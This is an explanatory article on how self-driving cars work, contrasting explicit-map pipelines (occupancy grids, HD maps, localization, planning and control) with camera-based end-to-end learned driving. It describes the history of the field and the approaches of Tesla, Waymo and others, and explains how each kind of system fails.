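# Driving from cameras by learned prediction and driving with explicit maps: how each works and how each fails

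## The two approaches and the move from maps to learned prediction

A self-driving car converts sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. Engineers have taken two broad approaches to this. The older approach uses an explicit world model, a representation of the surroundings that engineers can read, such as a grid of free and occupied space or a list of nearby objects and lanes. Often the software also uses a prior map (an "HD map", for high-definition, in the industry), which the developer made before the drive and which records lanes, road edges, signals and often 3D geometry to within centimetres. The newer approach uses a neural network, trained on large amounts of recorded driving, to turn sensor input, mostly camera images, directly into a path for the car to follow. Most systems now on the road combine elements of both.

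Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a lane of a two-way street, next to roadworks marked with cones. A car with a prior map already has the lanes and kerbs stored. Its software locates the car on that map (localization), then detects the van and the cones and adds them to its model of the scene as objects with a size, a position and a speed. It must then determine whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic, and whether the car may cross the centre line to get past. In the classical design, programmers wrote the rules for these decisions. Because the cones are not on the map, the software also needs a way to let them override the mapped lane.

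A car that drives by learned prediction without a prior map has no stored lane to override. Its network takes in camera images and outputs a path, probably one much like the paths that human drivers took around vans and cones in the training recordings. The software does not need an explicit category for vans. The mapped car can fail here because the road has changed since the survey or because no rule fits, while the learned one can fail because nothing in its training looked enough like this street. Engineers may then struggle to find out why it failed.

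### Sensors and levels of automation

Cameras record colour and texture, and of the main sensors only they can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a camera image contains no distances, so software has to infer them. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing the reflections, which builds up a cloud of 3D points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is much coarser, but it also measures how fast an object is approaching, and it works in rain and fog too heavy for a camera. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the usual practice of combining all of these with satellite positioning and motion sensors, so that one sensor makes up for the weakness of another. A camera-only system has no radar or lidar to make up for the weaknesses of its cameras.

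How much a car's mistakes matter depends on whether anyone is there to correct them. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes a standard that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, but the car drives only within its operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and times for which it has approval. (Level 3 lets the driver look away but requires them to drive when the system asks. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere.)

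These levels specify who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of cars, known in the industry as "L2++", that can drive an entire city journey while the driver supervises. Such a car may handle the van and the cones exactly as a robotaxi would. But the driver catches some of its errors, so its record is hard to compare with a driverless car's.

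### Three separate choices

A self-driving developer can decide separately which sensors the car has, whether it carries a prior map, and how much of the software is learned. Arguments about self-driving tend to bundle these decisions together, and "Tesla against Waymo" has become a misleading shorthand for all three. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the roadmap of an open-source driving project, shows that they can be combined in different ways. Every design in it with learned perception has two versions, one with an HD map and one with the kind of 2D map a satnav uses. One end-to-end model that works with the Autoware software turns six camera images into a trajectory, while another family of end-to-end models takes lidar points, a detailed vector map and the state of the traffic lights as input. So an end-to-end system doesn't necessarily rely on cameras alone or drive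 without a map.

The software choice needs the most care because people use "end-to-end" for two different things. In a modular pipeline, engineers split driving into perception, prediction, planning and control, and define what each part passes to the next. For a nearby vehicle, the interface might have slots for its type, speed and turn signal, and any other information about the vehicle is lost. Alternatively, training can determine what the parts pass to each other. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's software still has distinct components, but they exchange learned vectors, and during training the error in the final driving decision flows back through all of them.

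End-to-end training does not require a monolithic model, which is a single network from sensor input to driving output with no separately specified modules. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," said Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov. Tesla and Wayve, a London company, present their systems as monolithic, though Understanding AI suspects them of playing down the modules they have. Wayve's own diagram, for example, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

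The table shows where five developers stand in late 2026. It includes Huawei, which supplies driving systems to several Chinese carmakers, because Huawei breaks the usual pairing of lidar with HD maps. It stopped depending on HD maps with the system it launched in 2023, but kept lidar.

| Developer | Sensors | Prior HD map | Software | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Cameras only | No | Single end-to-end network | Level 2 in customers' cars; driverless robotaxis in Texas |
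| Waymo | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes | A few large components with end-to-end training, plus a separate checking layer | Level 4 robotaxis |
| Wayve | Cameras; radar and lidar on some cars | No | End-to-end network with a safety sub-system | Supervised rides in London |
| Mobileye | Cameras for driver assistance; radar and lidar added for robotaxis | Yes, compiled from customers' cars | Modules, many of them learned | Mostly Level 2; US robotaxi service planned for 2027 |
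| Huawei | Cameras and radar; lidar on fuller versions | No | Large learned networks with a separate safety network | Mostly Level 2 |

Several of these rows cover a range. Tesla, for example, operates at two levels at once. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) that version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) reached its first users in November 2026 with an upgraded end-to-end network, and that the driver must still supervise it continuously. Tesla says critical driver interventions fell 25-fold, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that the company gives no baseline.

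Tesla's robotaxis have meanwhile begun driving without supervisors, a change Bonk (2026) described in August in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In September the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin, and by the 22nd of that month Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*. Dallas followed in November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉更新Robotaxi应急方案* (2026). Tesla still has far less experience than Waymo. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* gives totals of one million unsupervised miles for Tesla and 200 million for Waymo.

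Wayve sells software to carmakers and leaves much of the sensor choice to them. Its *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* advertises a system that needs no HD map and works with any vehicle's sensors. Driving Vision News (2026) tried a Wayve test car with cameras covering 360 degrees around the vehicle. Nissan (2025) demonstrated prototypes in Tokyo that combine Wayve's software with 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. Wayve (2026) began carrying Uber passengers in London in September, but CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* reports that the cars still have a person in the driver's seat.

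Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, has long taken a middle course on maps. It compiles its map from data collected by the cameras on customers' cars, rather than by survey vehicles. InsideEVs reports in *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet* that Volkswagen's ride-hailing subsidiary MOIA uses Mobileye's self-driving system. Popa (2026) observes in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the planned service will compete with Mobileye's own customers.

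### From robot maps to foundation models

Both approaches go back to Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. In 1985, Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes had a robot turn sonar readings into a grid of free and occupied space. Four years later, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. This early end-to-end driver used a laser as well as a camera. Kapse recounts that it took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right.

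Explicit models dominated the next two decades. In March 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race across the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered just over seven of roughly 140 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, used lasers to map the drivable ground ahead as it went. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and at first relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Its cars also used detailed maps made in advance.

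Learned steering returned in 2016, when the chip company NVIDIA trained a larger network to steer from camera images alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that such systems worked only for fairly simple highway driving.

Tesla's history shows that the three choices can be made at different times. In May 2021 it began delivering cars without radar in North America, but many of the driving decisions still came from engineers' code for years afterwards. That changed in 2024 with FSD version 12, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of handwritten rules with a single network.

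Waymo also changed its software, but kept its sensors and maps. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes a "foundation model" whose components pass learned representations to one another and are trained together end to end. The model also produces outputs that engineers can read, such as objects and elements of the road layout, and a separate layer checks the trajectories it proposes. Since then, it has made little sense to describe Waymo's software as handwritten rules. The remaining differences from Tesla are Waymo's sensors, its map and its readable intermediate outputs.

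### Why developers moved

Cost was an early factor in the move away from maps. An HD map requires surveying every street, then surveying it again when a road crew moves a lane. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that a commercial fleet may be able to afford lidar, constant map updates and careful sensor calibration, but that these are far less practical for cars sold to the public. They estimate that the hardware on a Waymo vehicle costs roughly ten times as much as the hardware on a comparable Tesla. Coverage matters as much as cost, because a robotaxi company can choose its cities, whereas a carmaker's customers will drive wherever they like. Autoware points out that a system without an HD map is available wherever an ordinary 2D map exists.

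Writing the rules was also difficult. In the van example, engineers must decide how long the car should wait before treating the van as parked, and whether that changes if its hazard lights are on, the driver is visible, or a cyclist is coming up behind. Each rule needs exceptions, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years on rare situations that people handle without much thought. Autoware lists merging, giving way and nudging past obstacles among the manoeuvres that are hard for the classical design. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular approach was easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Tesla's rival Waymo, similarly told Understanding AI that nobody can write down a list of variables sufficient for good driving.

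The move to learned prediction also required the means to train a better system. The idea behind NVIDIA's 2016 network was already old. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the change to scale, with millions of hours of driving from customers' cars and networks large enough to learn from them. A fleet also helps show where the software is weak, because each time a driver takes over, that moment can become training material without anyone labelling every frame. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old collection of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and reports that fewer, larger models make better use of data and computing power.

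It is harder to judge how much better the learned systems drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that by 2024–2025 learned systems had begun to beat modular ones on performance and passenger comfort. Comfort is a weak guide to safety, since a car can drive smoothly towards something it has failed to detect.

### Why some kept maps and lidar

Waymo argues for extra sensors on the grounds that software cannot recover information the sensors never captured. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios. He added that in training the company found visibility far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. That is plausible on physical grounds, but Waymo gave no figures, and the result concerns what the system can detect, not how often it crashes.

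Waymo treats its map as another input, a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads and leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity for what is new. Autoware likens an HD map to a sensor that doesn't need a line of sight. If a lorry hides a traffic light, the map still provides the light's position, though not its colour.

Waymo also kept the readable layer so its engineers could check it. If they know what was in a scene, they can compare that with the objects the software detected and test that part separately from the rest. A pure end-to-end system has no such layer to check, which is why Waymo warns of "black box" failures. Dolgov said the monolithic design makes it easy to start but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

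Waymo and Tesla both have an interest in the answer. Axios remarks that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also protect its long head start, while Tesla has sold millions of cars that have only cameras to drive by. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs a driver a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as aimed at Tesla, which trains on data from customers who remain legally responsible for their cars. The driverless Teslas in Texas weaken the strong form of Waymo's claim, since they show that a camera-only car can operate at Level 4 at least somewhere. They do not show how well such a car copes when its cameras have a poor view, and US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's software over this issue in October 2024.

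## How a car drives with an explicit map

The readable layer that Waymo kept comes from the classical design, in which software drives in six steps and engineers can inspect the result of each step. The software builds or loads a map, finds the car's place in it, adds the moving objects, predicts where they will go, plans a path and steers the car along it. Each step depends on an assumption, and the car fails in a particular way when that assumption is false.

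| Step | Result | Assumption | Failure if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or load a map | Free space, lanes, signals | The road still matches the map | The car follows an outdated lane or avoids something that has gone |
| Localize | Position and heading | Enough of the surroundings match the map | A wrong position, which shifts every mapped lane relative to the car |
| Add moving objects | List of objects with type, size and speed | Everything important fits one of the types | The software ignores or misjudges an object missing from its vocabulary |
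| Predict | Likely paths over the next few seconds | Road users behave like others of their type | The car prepares for a movement that doesn't happen |
| Plan | Path and speed | The earlier results are correct | An error passed down the pipeline turns into a manoeuvre |
| Control | Steering, throttle, brakes | The car responds as its vehicle model predicts | The car leaves the planned path, for example by skidding |

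### Occupancy grids

Moravec and Elfes developed their grid to get a usable map from a very imprecise sensor. *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (1984) describes their robot, which had a ring of 24 cheap Polaroid sonar units. Each unit sent out sound in a cone 30 degrees wide and measured the distance to the nearest thing that returned an echo. An echo from three metres away means that something stands somewhere along a wide arc at that distance, and that the space between the robot and the arc is probably empty.

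Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* explains that the inventors chose to map locations rather than objects. They divided the floor into six-inch cells and accumulated evidence about whether something occupied each one. A cell with no evidence counted as unknown, so the robot's planner could distinguish clear floor from floor that the sonar had not reached. As the robot moved, the empty part of one reading's sonar cone narrowed the arc where another reading indicated an object might be. A few hundred imprecise readings were enough to locate objects to within a foot.

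The formulas for combining readings were improvised at first. In 1988 Moravec, in *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots*, gave them a basis in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Let *o* stand for "this cell is occupied", A for the earlier readings, B for the new one, and L for the logarithm of the odds. If the readings are independent, then

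L(*o* | A, B) = L(*o* | A) + L(*o* | B) − L(*o*)

The last term is the log-odds of occupancy before any reading. Updating a cell therefore takes little more than an addition.

Suppose a cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, which is a log-odds of zero. Three readings then indicate "occupied", each with a reliability of 0.7. Each reading has odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and adds the natural logarithm of those odds to the cell's log-odds. A fourth reading indicates "free" and on its own would imply a 0.4 probability that the cell is occupied.

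| Reading | Added log-odds | Total log-odds | Probability of occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Occupied | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Occupied | +0.85 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Occupied | +0.85 | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| Free | −0.41 | 2.14 | 0.89 |

One contrary reading barely changes the result, which is useful when a sensor sometimes misses things. But the simple grid assumes that nothing moves. If the object was a car that has since driven off, it would take seven "free" readings at these reliabilities to bring the cell back below 0.5, and until then the map would show an obstacle that is no longer there.

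It also assumes that the readings are independent, which Moravec called a strong assumption. If all three "occupied" readings come from the same misleading reflection, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay near 0.7, but the arithmetic gives 0.93.

The great advantage of an occupancy grid over a list of objects is that it can represent an obstacle without identifying what it is. It records a cone, a cow or a fallen ladder in the same way, as occupied cells.

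### Stanley's terrain map

Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 DARPA race, used a similar grid at speeds of up to 38 mph. It had an explicit world model but no prior HD map. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 waypoints with corridor widths and speed limits, and the car had to find the drivable ground within the corridor.

*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes a car with five lasers on its roof, tilted down at different angles. Each laser scanned a line across the ground ahead, and as the car moved, the lines built up a 3D surface. The software sorted the points into a grid and marked a cell as occupied if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 cm. A cell with readings but no such pair was marked drivable, and a cell with no readings was marked unknown.

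This rule produced many false obstacles. To calculate the height of a laser point, the software needs the car's pose (its position and orientation) when the laser fired. If the estimate of the car's pitch is wrong by half a degree, a point 30 m ahead shifts vertically by about 26 cm, well over the threshold. So when two lasers scanned the same flat patch at different moments, with different pitch errors, the software detected a step that wasn't there. In the team's labelled data, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacle, which was enough to force the car off the road.

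Equipment that could measure the pose accurately enough cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team instead noticed that the false steps grew with the time between the two scans. Two points that the lasers measured at nearly the same moment share the same pose error, so it cancels out, but over a longer interval the error drifts. The team therefore treated the measured height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time gap, and replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic test:

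p(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the height threshold and α is the confidence required to mark an obstacle. A 20 cm step between two points measured at the same time is strong evidence of a rock, but the same step between points measured further apart in time may be due to pose drift.

The data for tuning these thresholds came from human driving. A person drove only over clear ground, so the cells under the car served as examples of drivable terrain, and strips on either side stood in for obstacles. Together, the test and the tuning cut the false-obstacle rate on separate data from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, which suggests that the system did not achieve this by hardly ever marking an obstacle. This is only a rough check on missed obstacles because most of the ground in those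 strips was flat.

Stanley's lasers detected obstacles out to about 22 m, which was far enough to drive at 25 mph, but the team estimated that winning would take 35 mph. Its camera captured ground beyond 70 m. The software found a patch in the camera image that the laser map had classed as drivable and used the colours of its pixels as examples of road. It then searched for connected areas of similar colour further away. The colour model updated continuously and adapted in less than a second when the car moved from pavement to grass.

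For this extension, the team assumed that ground of a similar colour is equally drivable. Before Stanley reached the grass, the camera software classed it as non-drivable, although the car could easily cross it. The team therefore let the camera affect only the speed. If the software found no clear corridor within 40 m, the car slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers were sufficient. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes instead of 6 hours 54 minutes, and might have finished behind a rival from Carnegie Mellon.

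### The layers of an HD map

Terrain height is not enough for a city street, where a car also has to follow lanes, speed limits and signals. An HD map stores these in layers. *High-Definition Map Generation Technologies For Autonomous Driving* (2022) traces the concept to research at Mercedes-Benz in 2010 and describes a three-layer structure that the map suppliers TomTom and HERE both use. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023) gives a finer division into five layers, according to how often their contents change:

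- The base map is the initial map on which the others rest.
- The geometric layer holds sensor data, such as the 3D shape of kerbs and buildings.
- The semantic layer adds meaning, including lane boundaries, junctions, stop signs and traffic lights.
- The priors layer records what usually happens, such as the order in which lights change or how likely a vehicle is to occupy a particular parking space.
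- The real-time layer carries current traffic information.

In the example of the delivery van on the two-way street, the semantic layer would supply the centre line. The priors layer might record that vehicles often stop at that spot, which would make it more likely that the van has parked.

To make a map, Waymo (2020) has people drive sensor-equipped cars down every street, processes the lidar data into a 3D picture and adds information such as speed limits. It tests the map before releasing it to the fleet. Some of this information would be hard to get from sensors during a drive. In San Francisco, cars may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped near certain boarding areas, so Waymo stores those areas in its map. The map also records which side roads have stop signs. If a car on a side road approaches its stop sign too fast to stop, the software can react before that car enters the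 junction.

Surveying is slow, though Motional reports in *Technically Speaking* that machine learning has cut the time needed to map a city from weeks to days. A survey also captures whatever was in the street that day. Ochs, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *A Chef's KISS*, label the laser points by type so they can remove parked vehicles from the map. *GroundLoc* (2025) averages overhead images from the survey and gives less weight to measurements that vary a lot, because passing traffic often causes the variation.

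Keeping the map current has been easier than some developers feared. According to Nuro's *Exploring HD Mapping That Scales*, many features stay the same for months or years except near construction sites, so companies have been able to detect changes and repair the map. Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the stored map, reroute if necessary and share the change with the rest of the fleet. This protects later cars, but the first car to reach the change still has to notice it and drive safely with an outdated map.

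An outdated map affects some steps more than others. Woven by Toyota's *The Mapping Hierarchy of Needs* (2020) points out that a missing signpost rarely stops a car from finding its position, because plenty of other features remain. A mapped lane that no longer matches the road is more serious. The car may slow abruptly, pause or disengage when the software detects the mismatch. Missing the mismatch is worse, because the car may keep following the old lane after the markings have been repainted.

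Kodiak, which develops self-driving lorries, has a policy it calls "perception over priors". When a lorry's sensors contradict the map, the software follows the sensors and builds a temporary map as it drives. This is sensible when roads have changed, but it makes the map less useful when the sensors are wrong, as they may be in heavy rain. Kodiak's stored maps take up only kilobytes per mile, so the company can update the whole fleet almost daily.

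### Finding the car on the map

Satellite positioning can be wrong by a metre or more in a city, which is too much for a car in a narrow lane. The car therefore compares its surroundings with a stored map to find its position more precisely. In *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments* (2007), Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun did this with a laser map of the road surface and reached an accuracy of around 10 cm. *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (Levinson and Thrun, 2010) describes a version of the method that copes better with change.

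Their map divides the road into cells of 15 by 15 cm. Each cell stores the average infrared brightness that the lidar measured there and how much the measurements varied. To localize the car, the software considers a grid of possible offsets (x, y) from the satellite position and assigns a probability to each. It then repeats two updates, an arrangement known as a Bayesian filter. The motion update spreads the probabilities slightly over neighbouring offsets, because tracking the car's movement always introduces some drift. The measurement update applies Bayes' rule:

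P(x, y | z, m) = η · P(z | x, y, m) · P(x, y)

Here z is the new lidar data, m is the map, and η scales the probabilities so they add up to one. P(x, y) combines the satellite estimate with the result of the previous round. The software infers the pose from a known map, using the same rule that was used for the occupancy grid to infer the map from a known pose.

The middle term measures how well the scan would fit the map if the car really were at that offset:

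P(z | x, y, m) = ∏ exp[ −(m_r − z_r)² / 2(m_σ + z_σ)² ]^α

The product runs over all cells in the scan. In each cell, m_r and z_r are the average brightness in the map and the scan, and m_σ and z_σ are the corresponding standard deviations. The exponent α, which is below one here, gives the evidence less weight because the measurements are not fully independent.

Suppose the map and the scan differ by 40 units of brightness in one cell. If the combined standard deviation is 10, the exponential is about 0.0003, so the cell counts heavily against that offset. If the standard deviation is 40, perhaps because traffic often crossed the cell during the survey, the exponential is about 0.61 and the mismatch hardly matters. The filter therefore relies most on the parts of the road that looked the same on every pass.

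This reasoning would fail on a resurfaced patch of road, where the old map and the new scan could each be very consistent and still disagree. Levinson and Thrun therefore set a minimum for the combined standard deviation, which limits how much any one cell can count against a position.

They tested the method by mapping a large city block in July and driving it again in September for about ten minutes in dense traffic. The typical (root-mean-square) sideways error fell from 66 cm to 9 cm, and the error along the road from 87 cm to 12 cm. They had no independent survey of the car's true position, so they compared the results with a slower offline alignment of the lidar data. Any error common to both methods would not appear in these figures. However, the car later drove several hundred miles in city traffic without a localization failure.

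Levinson and Thrun acknowledge that the method can fail if the weather or the street changes enough. Snow, for example, could hide the whole road surface. The software also searches only within several metres of the satellite position, so it can't find the true position if the satellite error is larger than that. The planner receives a single position instead of the full set of probabilities. If the filter finds two equally likely positions, the formula averages them to a point halfway between, where the car almost certainly isn't.

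Even a perfect map can be harmful if the car estimates its position wrongly. If the estimate is one metre too far left, every stored lane and kerb is one metre out of place relative to the car. This local error matters more than global error, and Aurora's *The Atlas* explains that its map doesn't need to be globally accurate as long as the car can place itself relative to what is nearby.

A car can also match camera images to a map. *SegLocNet* (2025) uses a neural network to turn camera images into an overhead view, then aligns that view with either an HD map or an ordinary one. It uses only the roads and buildings from the ordinary map, to reduce errors caused by outdated map data.

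### Adding and predicting moving objects

A prior map leaves out the things most likely to hit the car, so the perception software has to detect them and, in the classical design, put each into a category. A typical detector passes on only a box and a label, as Kapse notes, so the later steps may get no information about the van's open rear door or the driver carrying a parcel, though either would help to show that the van has parked.

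Categories also cause trouble when an object fits none of them or seems to fit the wrong one. While mapping Los Angeles, Waymo came across hundreds of mannequins outside clothes shops, which software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. Waymo could use the recordings to train its models, but only because a mapping car had driven past the mannequins first. Stanley's grid, by contrast, registered solid things of any kind, but its software couldn't tell tall grass from rocks. A car that combines a grid with an object list can avoid an object it can't classify, but it has little basis for predicting how that object will move.

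Stanley did not predict how other vehicles would move. Race officials paused slower robots so that a faster one could pass them as stationary obstacles, and Thrun and colleagues state that the car could not have driven in traffic. City driving requires forecasting other road users' movements several seconds ahead. Waymo says its software works out many possible paths for each road user, allowing for differences in how cars, cyclists and pedestrians move. Because the forecast depends on the type of road user, mislabeling one leads to a wrong forecast.

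The map narrows down what other road users might do by showing where lanes lead and who should give way, but this helps only while people follow the rules. Waymo has shown one of its cars yielding to a driver going the wrong way down a one-way street. Software that considered only lawful paths would miss this case.

If prediction finishes before planning begins, the forecast also cannot account for the car's own next move. But whether another driver makes room at a merge often depends on whether the car starts to move over. A car with a purely sequential pipeline may therefore wait for a gap that would open only if it began to merge.

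### Planning and control

Stanley's planner used the map to choose a path. Ten times a second, it generated candidate paths that shifted the car left or right by different amounts, some gradually and some as sharply as the tyres allowed. It rejected any path the car could not physically follow. For the rest, it added up penalties for hitting obstacles, leaving the corridor and straying from the centre of the road, and chose the path with the lowest total. A planner for city streets also has to account for lanes, traffic lights and the predicted paths of other road users.

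The penalties also depend on assumptions. Stanley's planner treated unknown ground as drivable so that the car would not swerve around a puddle that reflected the laser beams away. It would also have treated a hole that returned no reading as drivable. A car can also hit an object it has detected if its software underestimates the harm of hitting it. This was one of the faults behind Waymo's 2024 recall, which followed a car's collision with a utility pole.

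The controller then keeps the car on the chosen path. Stanley's basic steering rule was

steering angle = ψ + arctan(k·x / u)

where ψ is the difference in direction between the path and the car, x is the car's sideways distance from the path, u is its speed and k sets the strength of the correction. On the path, x is zero and the front wheels simply point along it. The further the car strays, the more they turn back, and at higher speed the correction is gentler. Small errors shrink roughly as e^(−kt), so with k = 1 an error of 50 cm falls to about 18 cm after one second. The basic formula assumes that the tyres don't slip, and the team had to add corrections for skidding and for delays in the steering.

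A good controller will follow a bad path as accurately as a good one. During the race, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds. The late data got the wrong timestamps, so the software combined it with the wrong poses and put phantom obstacles on the map. Four times the car swerved to avoid them, because the planner and controller responded correctly to a faulty map. Once it drove briefly up the bank beside the road, and another time it swerved on an open lake bed with nothing in the way.

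In Kapse's everyday example of this problem, perception misclassifies a traffic light and the planner produces a path into a collision. Engineers can trace such an error afterwards. Stanley's team logged all its data and could replay it through the software, so when the map showed obstacles on an empty lake bed, they could trace them back to the lasers. This helps with the next drive but not the current one, because the basic pipeline has no way for a later step to check an earlier one while the car is moving.

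### Maps drawn live

A car can have lanes in its world model without storing a detailed map of them. In live map construction, a neural network maps the lanes from camera images during the drive. The network extracts visual features from each image and places them on a shared overhead grid, using each camera's known position and angle and a learned estimate of each feature's distance. A final stage converts the grid into lane dividers, road edges and crossings, often represented as points joined into lines. The rest of the pipeline can use the result much like a stored map.

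Developers commonly train such a network by comparing its output with surveyed HD maps of the same streets. A car without an HD map may therefore still use a network that learned much about road layouts from HD maps.

The live map shows the road as it is now, including a lane that workers moved this morning. Its accuracy depends on the cameras seeing enough and on the road resembling those in the training data. If either condition fails, the network may draw a plausible lane in the wrong place, and the car has no surveyed map to check it against. Accuracy in tests also depends heavily on whether the test streets were also used for training.

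Recent systems combine live and stored maps to reduce these errors. *D2HDMap* (2026) gives the network a stored map of drivelines, the paths vehicles follow along the road. Drivelines are not painted on the surface, so cameras cannot see them. They are especially useful at large junctions, where lane markings often stop at one side and resume at the other.

Other systems use ordinary cars to make the stored map. In *B²F-Map* (2026), the system adds the number and width of lanes to a simple navigation map, which production cars use as a starting point. Each car detects lane markings with its camera, aligns them with this rough map to improve its estimated position, and uses that position to map the markings more precisely. Cloud software then merges the results from many cars.

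Merging data from many cars averages out their random errors but is less effective against errors they share. The rough map is least accurate at slip roads and where lanes split or merge. If every car aligns itself with the same misplaced lane there, more data may only make the wrong position look more certain.

*CSMapping* (2025) also starts from crowdsourced observations, but adds learned knowledge of what roads look like. For an area of, say, 100 by 100 m, it searches for the map M that best explains the observations Z by maximising

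p(Z | M) · p(M)

The first factor measures how well the map fits the observations, and the second measures how plausible the map is as a road layout. Older methods usually omitted the second factor because nobody could specify by hand what makes a layout plausible. *CSMapping* learns this factor from existing HD maps with a diffusion model, a kind of network also used to generate images. This lets the system fill gaps where few cars have driven or where other vehicles hid the markings. At an unusual junction with sparse observations, however, the most plausible layout may be a common one that doesn't match the real junction.

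## How a car drives by learned prediction from its cameras

A live-mapping network draws lanes from camera images and sends them to a separate planner. Imitation learning can replace both with a single network. Developers record camera images and a human driver's actions at the same moments, then train the network to produce those actions from the images.

Let o_i be the sensor input at moment i of a recording and a_i what the driver did, either a steering angle or the car's path over the next few seconds. The network is a function f whose output depends on adjustable weights, θ. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

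L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ‖f_θ(o_i) − a_i‖²

This is the average squared difference between the network's output and the driver's action over N moments. For a single point on the path, an error of 1 m adds 1 to the sum and an error of 3 m adds 9. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly and repeats both steps many times over the whole collection.

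The squared-error loss penalises any departure from the human driver's path without regard to its consequences, so a path half a metre too far right adds the same loss on an empty road as beside a cyclist. It also trains the model to average the different ways people react to the same scene. Suppose half the recorded drivers stop behind a delivery van and half pass it at 20 km/h, and nothing in the images shows which will happen. The output with the lowest average loss is 10 km/h, which none of the drivers chose. Later designs avoid this by producing several candidate paths with a probability for each, or by sampling one path from those people might plausibly take.

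### ALVINN and NVIDIA's steering network

The first network to steer a van learned from artificial images of roads, not from human driving. Pomerleau (1989) explains in *ALVINN* that collecting real images of enough roads in enough conditions was impractical, and that any change in the camera's angle would have meant starting again. Pomerleau instead used a program with nearly 200 parameters to generate 1,200 training images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road.

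ALVINN had 45 output units for direction, each representing a different curve. The training target was a "hill" of values, with 1.00 at the correct unit, 0.89 on either side of it, and so on down to 0.10. The van followed the curve whose unit had the highest value. This arrangement let the network give high values to two directions at once without averaging them, and some of its hidden units responded to two possible road positions.

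On new artificial images, ALVINN came within two units of the correct curve about 90% of the time. It then steered a real van along a 400 m path through campus woodland, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. Carnegie Mellon's conventional software had driven the same course twice as fast, but it ran on a faster computer and had taken many months to develop, while ALVINN trained in half an hour once the road generator was ready. When Pomerleau replaced the laser input with an image of an obstacle-free scene, ALVINN drove no worse, though it only had to follow the road, not avoid obstacles.

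Pomerleau also foresaw that recordings of people driving well would contain few examples of how to return to the middle of the lane after a mistake, because good drivers stay near it. A later version did learn from a human driver. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that it needed to watch someone drive for less than five minutes, and that it worked both on unpaved roads and on roads with several marked lanes.

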